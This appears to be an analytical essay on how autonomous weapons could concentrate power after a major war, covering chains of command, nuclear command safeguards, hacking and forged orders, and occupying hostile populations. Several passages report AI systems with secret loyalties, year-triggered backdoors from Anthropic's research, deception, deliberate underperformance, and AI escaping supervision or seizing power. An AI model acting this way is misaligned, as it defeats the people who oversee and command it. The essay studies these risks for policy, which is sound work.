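Forethought does not expect this by default, because many people will press for military AI that follows the law, but it might happen anyway. A head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces, so a demand that robots obey him can sound proper. Military AI systems today follow instructions, and human operators are responsible for keeping their use legal. Once machines replace the operators, the machines would sometimes have to refuse illegal orders themselves. Generals may not trust them to do that, especially in a constitutional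 crisis when the authorities disagree about what is legal. If the designers build machines that don't judge whether orders are legal, whoever gives the orders gets a fully obedient force, even if none of the designers wanted a coup.

Forethought also argues that established democracies rarely have coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. A plotter has to overcome all of these expectations at once. With machines loyal only to him, he would have nobody to persuade. After taking power, he could even replace the people who had helped him.

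*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a parallel argument that doesn't assume anyone is plotting to take power. It argues that states and economies have served people fairly well partly because they could not run without them. Even the worst governments depended on people, and systems that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little reason to give its citizens a say.

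They also expect people and firms to stop investing in human skills once machines seem likely to take over the work. In an army, this could make the change hard to reverse. If a state stopped training young officers, it might have few people ten years later who could take command back from the machines.

The two papers differ on who would end up in control. Forethought worries most about one person with an obedient AI workforce. Kulveit and colleagues think much of the power may pass to the AI systems themselves, because they will work too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to supervise. If so, a dictator could lose control to his own AI systems, much as weak kings lost it to their ministers.

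Both arguments are based on incentives, since no country has an automated army to study. Their weakest step is going from replacing soldiers to replacing everyone a ruler depends on.

### Technicians, programmers and suppliers

An army without soldiers would still need people for a long time. In 2011 the US Air Force said keeping one Predator drone in the air around the clock took 168 people. Many of them watched video, which software can increasingly do. Others repaired engines, loaded missiles and ran satellite links. An automated force would also need programmers to retrain its models, staff for data centers and power stations, and workers in the factories that supply its parts.

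Unarmed workers and officials have defeated armed men before. In March 1920 a right-wing group under Wolfgang Kapp seized Berlin with several thousand troops, and the regular army would not fight them. The elected government fled, and a general strike shut down the city. Civil servants ignored Kapp's orders, and officials at the central bank would not pay out money on his signature. Kapp gave up within five days.

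Kapp needed trains and money at once, but a ruler with a large stock of autonomous weapons could hold out much longer. Soldiers who refuse to fire on a crowd block the order immediately. By contrast, if every drone mechanic walked out and the number of working drones then fell by 10 percent a month, more than half would still work six months later. In that time the ruler could bribe or arrest the mechanics, train new ones, and use the drones to guard the workshop.

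So replacing soldiers with machines would weaken the human check on a ruler well before it ended the ruler's dependence on people. Technicians could still bargain for wages, safety and perhaps some political power, but they would struggle to stop a massacre.

The programmers might be in the strongest position. If a great war left only thirty people who could retrain the targeting software, the ruler could not easily replace any of them. They could also do their work badly on purpose, or build a secret loyalty into the software. But the ruler could easily watch so few people and their families, and could afford to make the programmers very rich.

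Machines might eventually take over these jobs too. Forethought cites a rough estimate that running a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour, and that mass production could bring this below $1. Few mechanics could compete at that price. But the estimate depends on large factories, which a great war might destroy, and people would have to repair the robots until other robots could. A victor with intact industry might need human mechanics for only a few more years, while a commander relying on salvaged parts might always need them.

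### Whether the machines would obey

Dictators control people with fear and with appeals to loyalty, honor or sacrifice. Veitch (2025) argues in *Algorithmic A-Legality* that neither works on an AI agent, because nobody can imprison it and any devotion it expresses to the party is simulated. He expects AI to make authoritarian states less secure in the long run.

This seems wrong for simple weapons. A landmine works without being loyal to the army that laid it. A drone whose software only recognizes trucks and dives at them may hit the wrong truck, but it cannot object to an order to attack trucks or change sides.

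Veitch's argument is more convincing for systems that could do an officer's job, which would require them to interpret vague orders, make plans and report honestly on the results. Their reports might not be honest. Forethought noted in 2025 that developers could already train AI systems to deceive users about their intentions, although the deception was then basic and easy to discover. A system that quietly did its work badly could endanger a ruler as much as the stalling in Moscow endangered the plotters, and he might not notice until he needed the force.

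A ruler could give a disobedient machine the same order a thousand times in simulation and have programmers retrain it whenever it refused, which he could not do with a general. This would work less well if the machine could distinguish simulated orders from real ones, and he would also have to trust the programmers.

Disobedient machines would not necessarily protect anyone else either. The officers in Moscow held back partly because they did not want to kill their fellow citizens, but a machine might fail to carry out an order for reasons unrelated to the people it would harm. Forethought warns that AI systems with hidden goals of their own might help someone stage a coup and later seize power themselves.

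A ruler might avoid much of this risk by using only simple weapons. But someone or something must decide where to send them, which crowd is dangerous and when to stop. If people decide, the ruler again depends on officers, though far fewer than before. If advanced AI decides, he depends on a system that might not do what he wants. After a war that destroyed most data centers, he might have only the simple weapons and would need officers whether he trusted them or not.

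## Who can give orders to an automated force

A ruler who no longer needs soldiers still has to turn one decision into thousands of separate attacks. Militaries call the organization and information they use for this "command and control", as the former Pentagon official Paul Scharre explains in *Interview with a drone expert on the future of AI warfare*. He says AI would change command and control more dramatically than it would change the drones themselves. After a great war, the strongest person in a country might therefore be whoever can give orders to its machines, even if someone else holds the weapons depots.

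### How machines take over a chain of command

*Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026) describes a military as a network of command nodes, which are people or machines that receive orders and pass them down or carry them out. If the top commander orders the force to take and hold an island, the nodes below break this into smaller orders, such as steering a ship to certain coordinates or preparing the landing craft. The commander controls the force only because each layer does this faithfully.

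People who relay orders can also stall or refuse, as officers in Moscow did during the 1991 coup attempt, so a bad order from the top doesn't automatically reach the weapons.

Torges expects machines to replace these people from the bottom up. In an early case, the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, one crewed jet directs several drones that do the work of human wingmen. Next, a lead drone would receive a broad task, such as suppressing the air defenses in one sector, and divide it among a swarm. Machines ranked above the lead drones could then coordinate several swarms, until only one person was left at the top.

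Militaries have begun to automate some decisions, but nobody has built a fully automated network. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) lists systems that make targeting or coordination decisions in real time, some only demonstrated and others in service.

To see how fast the number of people falls, suppose a general has 10,000 drones. Ten commanders report to him, each commander has ten officers, each officer has ten pilots, and each pilot directs ten drones. Suppose also that half the drones could defeat everyone else in the country.

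| Layers that machines have replaced | People below the general | People he needs to send half the drones |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,110 | 555 |
| Pilots | 110 | 55 |
| Pilots and officers | 10 | 5 |
| Pilots, officers and commanders | 0 | 0 |

Replacing the pilots removes 90 percent of the people the general has to persuade, but 55 remain. The last step removes only ten people, but they are the last ones he has to persuade.

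Anyone who takes over the general's position controls the whole force. Torges lists foreign hackers, insiders who want to stage a coup, and the machines themselves if they are misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals their developers did not intend.

People who stay in the chain may have less influence than the table suggests. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argues that an operator who has to approve a thousand targets in a day is only rubber-stamping them. In a fictional scenario in Military Strategy Magazine, an officer wants to check a target, and her AI system warns that each minute of delay raises the risk to NATO forces by 42 percent. She can't check that number, and few officers would want to explain afterwards why they ignored it.

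Torges thinks such networks could emerge even if nobody wants to concentrate power. Machines don't tire, and once a rival automates, an army may feel it has to do the same.

Armies have a reason to spread out their command posts, so that an enemy can't disable the whole command system by destroying one site. But this mostly protects equipment and doesn't necessarily divide authority, since ten scattered command posts can all pass on one person's orders.

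### Integrity, containment and soundness

Torges borrows three safeguards from nuclear weapons, which also put enormous force in a few hands. Integrity of command means the force acts only on genuine orders, which requires authentication and well-protected systems to carry the orders. Containment limits how much of the force any one node can command. Soundness of command means checking the orders themselves, either by requiring a second party to agree to them or by having nodes further down refuse them on narrow grounds such as illegality.

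Commanders have good reasons to want integrity and containment, which protect their control against hackers, mutineers and faulty machines. Soundness of command restricts commanders, so Torges expects them to resist it. They usually have to agree before anyone can introduce it.

Dividing control of a force among unrelated systems can limit the damage from hacking. Suppose, for illustration, that hackers have a 10 percent chance each year of taking over any given control system. If one system runs the whole force, there is a 10 percent chance of losing everything. If five unrelated systems each run a fifth of the force, the chance of losing at least one rises to 41 percent, but the chance of losing three or more, and so most of the force, falls below 1 percent. This only works if the systems are unrelated. If all five use a component with a 5 percent chance of a fatal flaw, the chance of losing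 most of the force rises to about 6 percent.

A great war could undo the division of control over a country's drones without any hacking. Suppose five generals each command a fifth of the drones, so that none of them can beat the other four together. If the enemy destroys four of the forces, the fifth general commands all the remaining drones without having gained any. A peacetime cap on how many drones a general may command would not prevent this. Someone would have to redistribute the remaining drones to divide control again, and the fifth general would have to allow it.

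Forethought recommends that no single person should direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup. A president should welcome this limit on generals. The limit is much harder to apply to a president who formally commands every armed service, because a court, a legislature or some other body would need the technical means to block his orders.

Machines could also refuse orders. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) asks whether AI systems that control dangerous weapons can allow the kind of disobedience that people have shown. The usual example is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 distrusted a new warning system that reported incoming American missiles and did not pass on the alert. The paper suggests that if disobedience is too risky, perhaps nobody should build the system.

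A machine that can refuse orders will sometimes refuse a proper one, and an enemy might learn how to trigger a refusal. The bigger problem here is that a ruler who controls the software updates can delete the rule that makes the machine refuse. Refusals would protect the public only if someone independent of the ruler had to approve every software change.

### What nuclear command has achieved

American nuclear forces must always be able to carry out a president's launch order, and must never launch or detonate a weapon by accident or without that order. Cortino and Murphy (2026) call this an "always/never" requirement in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*.

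Ensuring that nuclear weapons are never used without authorization depends partly on coded locks. According to Dumbacher, in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, these "permissive action links" have prevented unauthorized use of American weapons since the 1960s. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer, said that for years the Air Force kept the codes for its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force denies this. If Blair was right, people who care mainly about speed can resist even measures that protect the integrity of command.

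Two-person rules guard against a rogue crew. In a Minuteman launch center, two officers have to turn their keys at the same time, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. Crews in two separate centers normally have to do this before a missile can launch.

But the US president has sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons. He can give the order without consulting anyone, Dumbacher explains, and the military must carry out any legal launch order. If he does consult his military advisers, they must then transmit and implement whatever he decides, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). China concentrates the authority in a similar way. Only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also heads the Communist Party, can order a launch, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*.

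The US president's sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons began partly as a restraint on generals. Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, traces it to the summer of 1945. The secretary of war and the army chief of staff had approved the directive for the air force to drop an atomic bomb on Japan, and to drop more as soon as they were ready. President Truman took control of any further use that August. Knight-Boyle thinks he did so largely because others had left him out of the earlier planning. The National Security Council made his control official policy in 1948.

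The rule that kept generals from starting a nuclear war left the president free to start one alone. About 61 percent of Americans are uncomfortable with this, but bills to limit a president's power to strike first have attracted few supporters in Congress. Congress could probably change part of the arrangement because, according to Brookings' *Reference Sheet on Nuclear Command and Control* (2020), the president's authority rests on ordinary statutes as well as on his constitutional role.

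This record supports Torges's prediction about incentives. The United States has spent decades developing locks, codes and procedures to constrain everyone below the president, but has added almost no formal check on the president himself. In 1974, as Richard Nixon's presidency collapsed, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told commanders to check unusual White House orders with him first. He had no legal power to veto a launch, so his instruction depended entirely on officers being willing to call him.

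### Did the bomb make presidents into monarchs?

The historian Garry Wills argued in *Bomb Power* (2010) that the atomic bomb changed the American presidency. In his account, the government learned from the Manhattan Project how to run huge programs in secret, without real oversight by Congress. Then, because one person had to be able to order an attack at any moment, it came to seem natural for presidents to act alone in other matters too.

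In *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014), the literary scholar Elaine Scarry argues that nuclear weapons are incompatible with democracy. She calls them "out-of-ratio" weapons because a very small number of people can use them to kill millions. In her account, a leader who wanted a conventional war needed consent from the legislature that declared it and then from the people who had to fight it, but a nuclear war requires neither.

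Sole authority over nuclear weapons has not kept any president in office. Voters removed Gerald Ford in 1976, Jimmy Carter in 1980, George H. W. Bush in 1992 and Donald Trump in 2020, and each of them had thousands of warheads at the time. The threat of impeachment forced Nixon out. Wills and Scarry could still be right about who decides on war, but they seem wrong if they mean that control of the bomb gives a president control of the country.

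However, this reply is much less reassuring about autonomous weapons, because they could help a president stay in power and nuclear weapons can't. A president can't use a nuclear warhead against protesters in Washington without destroying his own capital, but he could send small drones against a crowd, a courthouse or opposition leaders and leave the rest of the city untouched. The survival of American elections under one-person control of nuclear weapons is therefore little evidence that they would survive one-person control of autonomous weapons.

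### Control from outside the chain of command

Autonomous weapons may obey someone other than the person with the legal right to command them. One reason is a secret loyalty, which is an AI system's hidden disposition to serve someone other than its apparent principal. In Forethought's story, the AI project leader Nathan Reeves takes power this way. A whole army of machines might descend from a few compromised systems.

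Researchers have deliberately built simple examples of models that misbehave only under certain conditions. In work published in 2024, a team at Anthropic trained a language model to write safe code when its instructions gave the year as 2023, and to insert weaknesses when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behavior. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* describes the military equivalent, a model that behaves normally in testing but targets friendly forces under specific conditions.

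Forethought recommends that auditors examine the models, their training data and their training code. Such an audit requires skilled people, computers and records from before the war. A victor who took over a defeated state's drones might have none of these, and would then have to choose between trusting the software and erasing it.

The second way to gain control of an automated force is to break into its systems. Some attacks only mislead a weapon, for example by feeding it false sensor data, and give the attacker no lasting advantage. But an attacker who reaches a coordinating node, or the system that distributes software updates, may be able to direct every machine that relies on it. How much control the attacker gains depends on how well the network contains the breach and whether the owner notices in time to cut the connection.

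Suppliers already have some power over military AI. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that US Central Command used Claude, a model made by the private company Anthropic, through the Maven targeting software in the 2026 war with Iran. Earlier that year, Anthropic had refused to lift its limits on using its models in autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk.

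In that dispute the supplier could withhold a service but could not command any weapons. The state could also punish it by switching to another supplier. A supplier would be far more dangerous if the weapons could not work without its updates and no competitor could replace it. Forethought therefore advises governments to buy military AI from several independent providers, but a great war might leave only one of them in business.

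Control would also depend on where the software runs. A company can shut off a model in its own data center, but it loses that ability if the data center burns down. It can't shut off a copy stored inside a drone unless it built in a way to do so.

### Forged orders and broken codes

A drone needs a way to tell its commander's orders from an impostor's. One common method is a digital signature. The commander signs each order with a secret key, and every drone carries a matching public key that can check the signature but can't create one. Anyone who could work out the secret key from the public one could forge orders that the whole force would accept.

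On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased AI models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses have always existed because they are in the underlying mathematics. The companies said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods meant to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to these standards in the first half of 2027.

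They named no algorithms, so outsiders can't tell whether any weapon relies on a vulnerable one. Many military systems also authenticate messages with secret keys that the sender and receiver share, and this method depends on different mathematics.

Newer cryptographic methods can fail too. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. No system in use was at risk. Cryptographers come to trust a method after many of them have tried and failed to break it, but after a great war there might be few cryptographers left to do this.

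A bank can change its cryptography with an update, but somebody has to reach every stored drone to update it, and some drones may have the old method built into their chips. A commander with 10,000 drones and no engineers might have to keep using a broken method. A rival who knew the weakness could then take control of the drones without fighting for them.

### What a great war does to command

Cryptography can also enforce rules about who may order an attack. Engineers could build drones that accept an attack order only if three of five named officials have signed it. Suppose each official can be reached 80 percent of the time in peacetime, independently of the others. At least three would then be available 94 percent of the time. If an enemy attack lowered each official's chance of being reached to 40 percent, at least three would be available only 32 percent of the time. If one signature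 were enough, the force could still get an order 92 percent of the time during such an attack.

A government that expects a devastating attack therefore has a legitimate military reason to let one person act alone. It would probably do so just before or during the war, when few people would object.

Emergency powers have a similar effect. *Hold Fast* (Curlee, 2026) recounts that in June 2026 both houses of Congress voted to order American troops out of the war with Iran. The resolution did not have the force of law, and the war went on. Courts were more effective at limiting the use of troops at home. In December 2025 the Supreme Court refused to let the president send National Guard troops into Chicago. But a ruling like that works because officers accept it as binding, and drones built to obey one person could carry out that person's orders despite the ruling.

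*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), which is about smaller wars, suggests that conflict makes officials more willing to give AI systems access to important information and control over actions. It presents this as a hypothesis that still needs testing. It also says AI could strengthen institutions through better records, better coordination and less corruption. Reliable records of who ordered what might help a court after a war, provided the ruler did not control them.

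War also kills or isolates the people who are supposed to give orders. After a gunman shot Ronald Reagan in March 1981, hospital staff threw away the president's clothes with his nuclear code card in a pocket, and the FBI later recovered the card from the trash, according to Knight-Boyle. In August 1991 the plotters in Moscow cut Mikhail Gorbachev's communications, including his link to the Soviet nuclear forces. He was still the lawful commander, but for three days he could not exercise that authority.

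States have prepared for such losses by delegating authority in advance. In the late 1950s President Eisenhower gave some senior commanders permission to use nuclear weapons if an attack cut them off from him. Each British prime minister writes a letter for the commanders of the missile submarines to open if the government has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system that could pass the launch decision to a few duty officers in a bunker if the leadership went silent after a nuclear attack.

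The United States also tried to make sure orders would get through. In the 1960s it developed a rocket that would broadcast launch codes if leaders could not send them any other way. Its nuclear command network, which has to work during and after an attack, now includes perhaps 250 separate systems, according to an estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025). Few armies could afford anything similar for cheap drones.

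Armies delegate decisions even in ordinary battles. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* describes how Prussian generals came to rely on junior officers' judgment because nineteenth-century armies were too spread out and moved too fast for central command. Automation might reverse this, since a fast computer with a satellite link could direct distant units from one headquarters. If the war destroyed the satellites, local commanders would again have to decide for themselves.

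Each of these wartime changes can therefore centralize control or scatter it.

| Change | Centralizes control if | Scatters control if |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency powers | One leader takes over approvals that several people used to share | Generals or governors receive powers over their own regions |
| Lost officials | One survivor holds all the working keys | Several survivors claim the same office |
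| Delegated authority | The leader can cancel it remotely | Local commanders keep it after the fighting stops |
| Broken communications | One group owns the only working network | Each depot obeys whoever is nearby |

Centralized control is more likely in a victorious state with working networks, and scattered control in a ruined country.

Much would depend on what engineers decided before the war that a weapon should do after losing contact with its commander. If it keeps following its last order, it may go on attacking after the war has ended. If it accepts orders authorized with a key held locally, whoever has that key controls it. If it shuts down until it receives a new authorization, a warlord who captured ten thousand of them could use them only for parts until somebody replaced the software. Shutting down would be the best protection against private armies, but it would also let an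 enemy disarm the country by destroying one headquarters, so generals who expect a great war will probably ask for local keys.

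## Governing a hostile population with autonomous weapons

A small group whose machines obey every order still has to govern people, many of whom may hate it after a great war. Earlier rulers of hostile populations needed many soldiers and police. Several writers have argued that ordinary people have political rights partly because rulers needed them for these jobs, and that they could lose those rights if autonomous weapons took their place.

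### Cheap weapons and political rights

In his 1945 essay on the atomic bomb, Orwell proposed as a general rule that despotism tends to follow when the dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make, and that "the common people have a chance" when it is cheap and simple. He called tanks, battleships and bombers tyrannical weapons, and rifles, muskets, longbows and hand grenades democratic ones. Almost any country could make a musket. The breech-loading rifle was more complicated, but it was cheap and easy to smuggle, so Boers, Moroccans and even Tibetans could fight for their independence and sometimes win. Orwell expected exceptions to the rule, and he thought a simple weapon helped the weak only as long as the strong had no way to counter it.

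In *Military Organization and Society* (1954), the sociologist Stanislav Andreski argued that inequality shrinks when a large share of the population fights. He called this share the military participation ratio. *The economics of social stratification in premodern societies* (Rowthorn, Guzmán and Rodríguez-Sickert, 2011) defines it as the number of warriors divided by the number of peasants and builds a model around it. In the model, both classes have children until their numbers stop growing. A warrior's child costs more to raise because he needs weapons and training, so warriors need higher incomes than peasants to replace themselves. If weapons become more expensive, the society ends up with fewer warriors, and each is richer relative to a peasant.

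Andreski also predicted that better transport and the growing advantage of organized forces over unarmed people would make holding down the world's population "fairly easy" (quoted in History News Network's *Stanislav Andreski*, 2005). He doubted that even the United States would keep its liberal traditions if it ruled the world.

The political scientists John Ferejohn and Frances McCall Rosenbluth argued that democracy grew out of wars that required both manpower and money. In a passage from their book, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Forged Through Fire* (2017), they ask whether the bargain between rich and poor will survive once defense depends less on the masses.

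History fits these ideas only loosely. Foot soldiers with pikes and longbows, often from city militias, were beating knights before firearms arrived, according to a book review in Chronicles. Some Swiss cantons had both pikemen and citizens' assemblies, but England remained a monarchy after its archers won at Crécy in 1346 and Agincourt in 1415. Tsarist Russia gave its conscripts modern rifles in the 1890s and remained an autocracy. Armed soldiers helped bring down the monarchy in 1917, but a one-party dictatorship replaced it within a year.

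The longbow also shows that rulers choose weapons with revolt in mind. It was better than the crossbow, cheap and easy to make, but a king who wanted archers had to let many of his subjects train with a weapon they could use against him. *Institutionally Constrained Technology Adoption* (Allen and Leeson, 2015) argues that only England was politically stable enough to take that risk, while rulers in France and Scotland kept the crossbow. So a cheap weapon may spread because a ruler already feels safe. By the same logic, an insecure ruler should find autonomous weapons attractive, since he can build a large force without arming his subjects.

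### Better-armed autocracies since 1820

*Jumping the Gun* (Hariri and Wingender, 2023) tested the link between weapons and democracy in every independent country from 1820 to 2010, using records of when each country adopted each of 29 arms technologies. The University of Copenhagen's *Modern arms technologies help autocratic rulers stay in power* lists six types: small arms, machine guns, artillery, tanks, attack aircraft and combat helicopters. The data show whether a government had a technology, but not how many weapons it owned.

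Hariri and Wingender report in *The Perils of Modern Arms* that, at the same income per person, autocracies with more advanced arms than the median were half as likely to become democracies as those with less advanced arms. The university puts the difference in the yearly chance of democratization between the best- and worst-armed autocracies at about 1.3 percentage points. If that chance were 2.6 percent for poorly armed autocracies and 1.3 percent for well-armed ones, about 55 percent of the poorly armed would become democracies within 30 years, compared with 32 percent of the well-armed.

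Much of the difference appears when people revolt. Popular uprisings contributed to about two in three successful democratizations in the period, but they made democracy significantly more likely only where weapons were not ahead of economic development. Western Europe got modern industry and modern weapons together, while most other countries imported the weapons long before they industrialized, so their middle classes faced far better-armed governments.

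A simple comparison can't prove that the weapons made the difference, because a dictator who expects a revolt may buy more tanks. Hariri and Wingender therefore used an instrumental variable, something that changes a country's weapons but, by assumption, affects its politics in no other way. They chose the adoption of weapons in other countries, giving more weight to nearby ones. A government whose neighbors have tanks tends to get tanks sooner, regardless of how its own people view it. The analysis then uses only the part of each country's arms level that adoption elsewhere predicts.

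The assumption could fail because neighbors who buy tanks might also threaten war, trade more or spread political ideas. Hariri and Wingender looked for links between their instrument and income, trade, wars and smaller military disputes, and concluded that there were none.

In *A Comment on Jumping The Gun*, Sen, Maitra and Cameron (2023) reran the study with the original data and code and reproduced its main results. The results also held when they left out any one country, decade or region. Giving old technologies less weight produced similar estimates, though some became less statistically significant.

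Sen and colleagues' check on the instrument was less reassuring. They shuffled its values 1,000 times and counted how often the shuffled version was linked to each of the four factors as strongly as the real one. This happened once for income, 21 times for wars, and never for trade or military disputes. The real links are therefore unlikely to be due to chance, and the method works only if there are none. Sen and colleagues call the links statistically significant but conclude only that it is "somewhat less clear" whether the original checks hold. They note that limited computing power forced them to use a simplified test. Shuffling also breaks up patterns across neighboring countries and successive years, which can make an accidental link look real.

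The association between better arms and fewer democratizations therefore seems solid. The claim that the arms caused it is plausible but less secure.

Hariri and Wingender quote Orwell's rule in support of their findings, but their explanation depends on the cost of doing damage rather than the price of each weapon. A tank costs far more than a musket, yet modern arms do more damage per dollar and per soldier. Rulers can therefore manage with less tax money and "fewer loyal men", as Wingender put it in a quotation published by Scientia. *A new data set on arms technology adoption 1816-2023* (Hariri and Wingender, 2025) reports that at the same level of military spending, countries with better arms have fewer military personnel.

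Advanced arms made every kind of regime change less likely except military coups. This makes sense, because the officers who could overthrow the ruler were the ones who had the tanks. A force that obeyed only the ruler might make coups less likely too.

### Where autonomous weapons fall under Orwell's rule

The body of a small autonomous drone costs a few hundred dollars, which makes it comparable to a rifle in price. But a large autonomous force also depends on scarce chips and software, so it is closer to a battleship.

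Andreski's idea concerns how many people have to take part, so the table gives rough guesses for that number as well as for price.

| Weapon | Who can make it | People needed to use 1,000 at once |
|---|---|---|
| Rifle | Most countries and some workshops | 1,000 |
| Tank | A small number of countries | 3,000 to 4,000 |
| Small drone with a pilot | Workshops with imported parts | About 1,000, plus helpers |
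| Small autonomous drone under shared software | Workshops for the body, few teams for the software | Perhaps a few dozen |

Orwell never considered a weapon that is cheap to make and needs hardly anyone to operate it. The weapons he called tyrannical still needed crews. If one person can direct a thousand cheap drones, the low price helps whoever has the software, the parts and a safe place to assemble the drones, and after a great war that would most likely be the victor. If the software also became cheap and easy to copy, rebels could use the same weapons. The low price might then help them more than the victor, because a few dozen rebels are much easier to hide than a few thousand.

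### Rebels with drones

On October 27, 2023, three ethnic armed groups attacked army positions across northern Myanmar. They fitted commercial and agricultural drones with small bombs and flew them over hilltop bases that infantry would have struggled to storm. The army had jets and artillery but few defenses against small drones. In January 2024, more than 2,000 soldiers surrendered in the town of Laukkai.

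The army then answered by acquiring large numbers of drones, many of them Chinese, and jamming the rebels' radio links. China also restricted exports of drone parts, which hurt the rebels more than the government. In October 2025 the army retook the towns of Kyaukme and Hsipaw. The drones had worked for the rebels while the army was unprepared, which is the condition Orwell attached to his rule.

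Syrian rebels used homemade drones in the offensive that toppled Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, but much of his army had stopped fighting by then, so it is hard to know how much the drones mattered.

People piloted nearly all the drones in these wars. The rebels in Myanmar had plenty of motivated pilots, and autonomy makes that advantage less valuable. But an autonomous drone also needs no radio link for the army to jam. Rebels would gain the most from simple autonomy, such as a drone that finds a parked aircraft by itself. A government could gain more from software that coordinates thousands of machines, because only a government is likely to have that many.

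Even a weak rebel force with drones could endanger a ruler. It might kill officials, burn fuel depots and hit the antennas that carry orders to his autonomous weapons, but such attacks would fall far short of taking the capital.

### The dispute over robots and consent

The 2026 essay *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* argues that the age of mass armies may be ending. Its author expects military strength to depend on information and mass-produced smart weapons, so a state may no longer need popular support to arm itself. Robot soldiers might follow orders that people would balk at, and finding and destroying dissenters might become fairly cheap.

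Empires often recruited police from a different ethnic group than the people they controlled, because resentment between the groups made brutality easier. One argument is that autonomous weapons could also make brutality easier, on a large scale and without bribery. Rulers could then ignore mass protests, though they would still worry about hackers and saboteurs.

One commenter makes a better argument than the essay does, which is that occupying a country is harder than winning the war. The commenter argues that occupations fail unless people accept the new government as legitimate. Without legitimacy, a conqueror can't draw wealth from a modern economy, so he has little reason to stay. The commenter estimates, without giving a source, that when governments shoot protesters, they lose between 5 and 20 percent of the occupations that follow.

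A second commenter replies that this assumes the ruler needs the people, and that he could do without their approval if robots could guard mines and other robots could turn the ore into more robots. The first answers that no number of robots could protect a mine from a truly hostile population unless the ruler was willing to kill or drive out everyone nearby. A third says the disagreement probably depends on whether he would be willing to do that.

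Events in the Niger Delta give some support to the skeptic's view. From 2006, militants there blew up pipelines and kidnapped oil workers, cutting Nigeria's oil output by about a quarter. Soldiers could not stop them. In 2009 the government offered the militants an amnesty with monthly payments, and production recovered. The skeptic would expect such a settlement, since it gave the people who could sabotage the oil a reason to stop.

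Soldiers can't watch all of a pipeline that runs for hundreds of miles through swamps and villages, but drones circling day and night might be able to. Offshore oil platforms have no villages around them. So the essay's argument seems strongest for a rich deposit in an empty place, and weakest for a city, where wealth comes from millions of people turning up for work.

Another commenter says the skeptic gives too much weight to the wars of the 2000s and 2010s. The commenter argues that in newer wars, such as those in Ukraine and Iran, the attacker could settle for destroying the enemy's air defenses and factories without winning an occupation. That is a fair point about foreign rivals, whom a victor might keep weak this way without governing them. But it doesn't help him at home, because he has to live among his own subjects and, as the skeptic points out, a protest can force a government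 to occupy its own cities.

### An occupation force for 40 million people

An old rule of thumb among military planners is that an occupation needs 20 security personnel for every 1,000 inhabitants. Occupying a country of 40 million people would take 800,000.

The figure of 20 troops per 1,000 people comes mainly from Quinlivan's 1995 article *Force Requirements in Stability Operations*. He looked at 13 cases, according to The Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency* (2016). In a later update, he used the ratio to argue that stabilizing Iraq, with its 25 million people, would require 500,000 foreign troops. McGrath's US Army study *Troop Density* traced the ratio to questionable assumptions.

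The size of occupying forces relative to the population has varied widely. *A Historical Basis for Force Requirements in Counterinsurgency* (Goode, 2010) gives 2.2 per 1,000 inhabitants for occupied Germany after the Second World War, nearly 60 for French forces in Algeria, and more than 150 for Russian forces in Chechnya in 2003. The figure for Germany depends on the date. An analyst quoted in The Washington Times (2022) put it at 89.3 in 1945, probably because he counted the armies that had just won the war.

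*Force Sizing for Stability Operations* (Kneece, Adesnik and colleagues, 2010) tested the ratio of troops to inhabitants on 41 counterinsurgency campaigns. It estimated a 50 percent chance of success at 16 troops per 1,000 inhabitants and 75 percent at 40. *Ukraine may prove to be Putin's Afghanistan*, a column in Washington State's Herald newspaper (HeraldNet), gives an average of 13 per 1,000 for establishing security after successful military operations.

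| Personnel per 1,000 inhabitants | Where the figure comes from | Force for 40 million people |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | Occupied Germany, in Goode | 88,000 |
| 13 | Average in the HeraldNet column | 520,000 |
| 16 | 50 percent chance of success, in Kneece and colleagues | 640,000 |
| 20 | The planning ratio | 800,000 |
| 40 | 75 percent chance of success, in Kneece and colleagues | 1.6 million |
| Nearly 60 | French forces in Algeria, in Goode | Nearly 2.4 million |

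Kneece and colleagues defined success broadly, counting any campaign that the government side did not lose militarily, including stalemates. Goode notes that France won militarily in Algeria but then gave the country up. Kneece and colleagues also counted only people living where the fighting was, so a ruler facing revolt in one province would need far fewer than 800,000 personnel.

A real case gives a similar result to the hypothetical one. VoxUkraine estimated that Russia would need between 667,123 and 865,769 troops to occupy all of Ukraine, which had roughly 40 million people. Russia invaded in 2022 with about four soldiers per 1,000 inhabitants.

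The Dupuy Institute prefers to compare troops with insurgents. In its 83 cases, governments with more than ten troops for each insurgent nearly always won. If one person in a thousand took up arms in a country of 40 million, the government would need 400,000 troops to outnumber the 40,000 insurgents ten to one. This measure suits machines better because it bases the size of the force on the fighting. But the ruler has to know how many insurgents there are, and harsh rule may create more.

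### Which of these jobs machines could do

Machines should be good at watching and guarding. An army needs about five people to keep one sentry at a gate around the clock, because people sleep, take leave and fall ill. An armed robot with a camera needs power and an occasional mechanic. Drones can also patrol roads, enforce a curfew and follow a car across a city.

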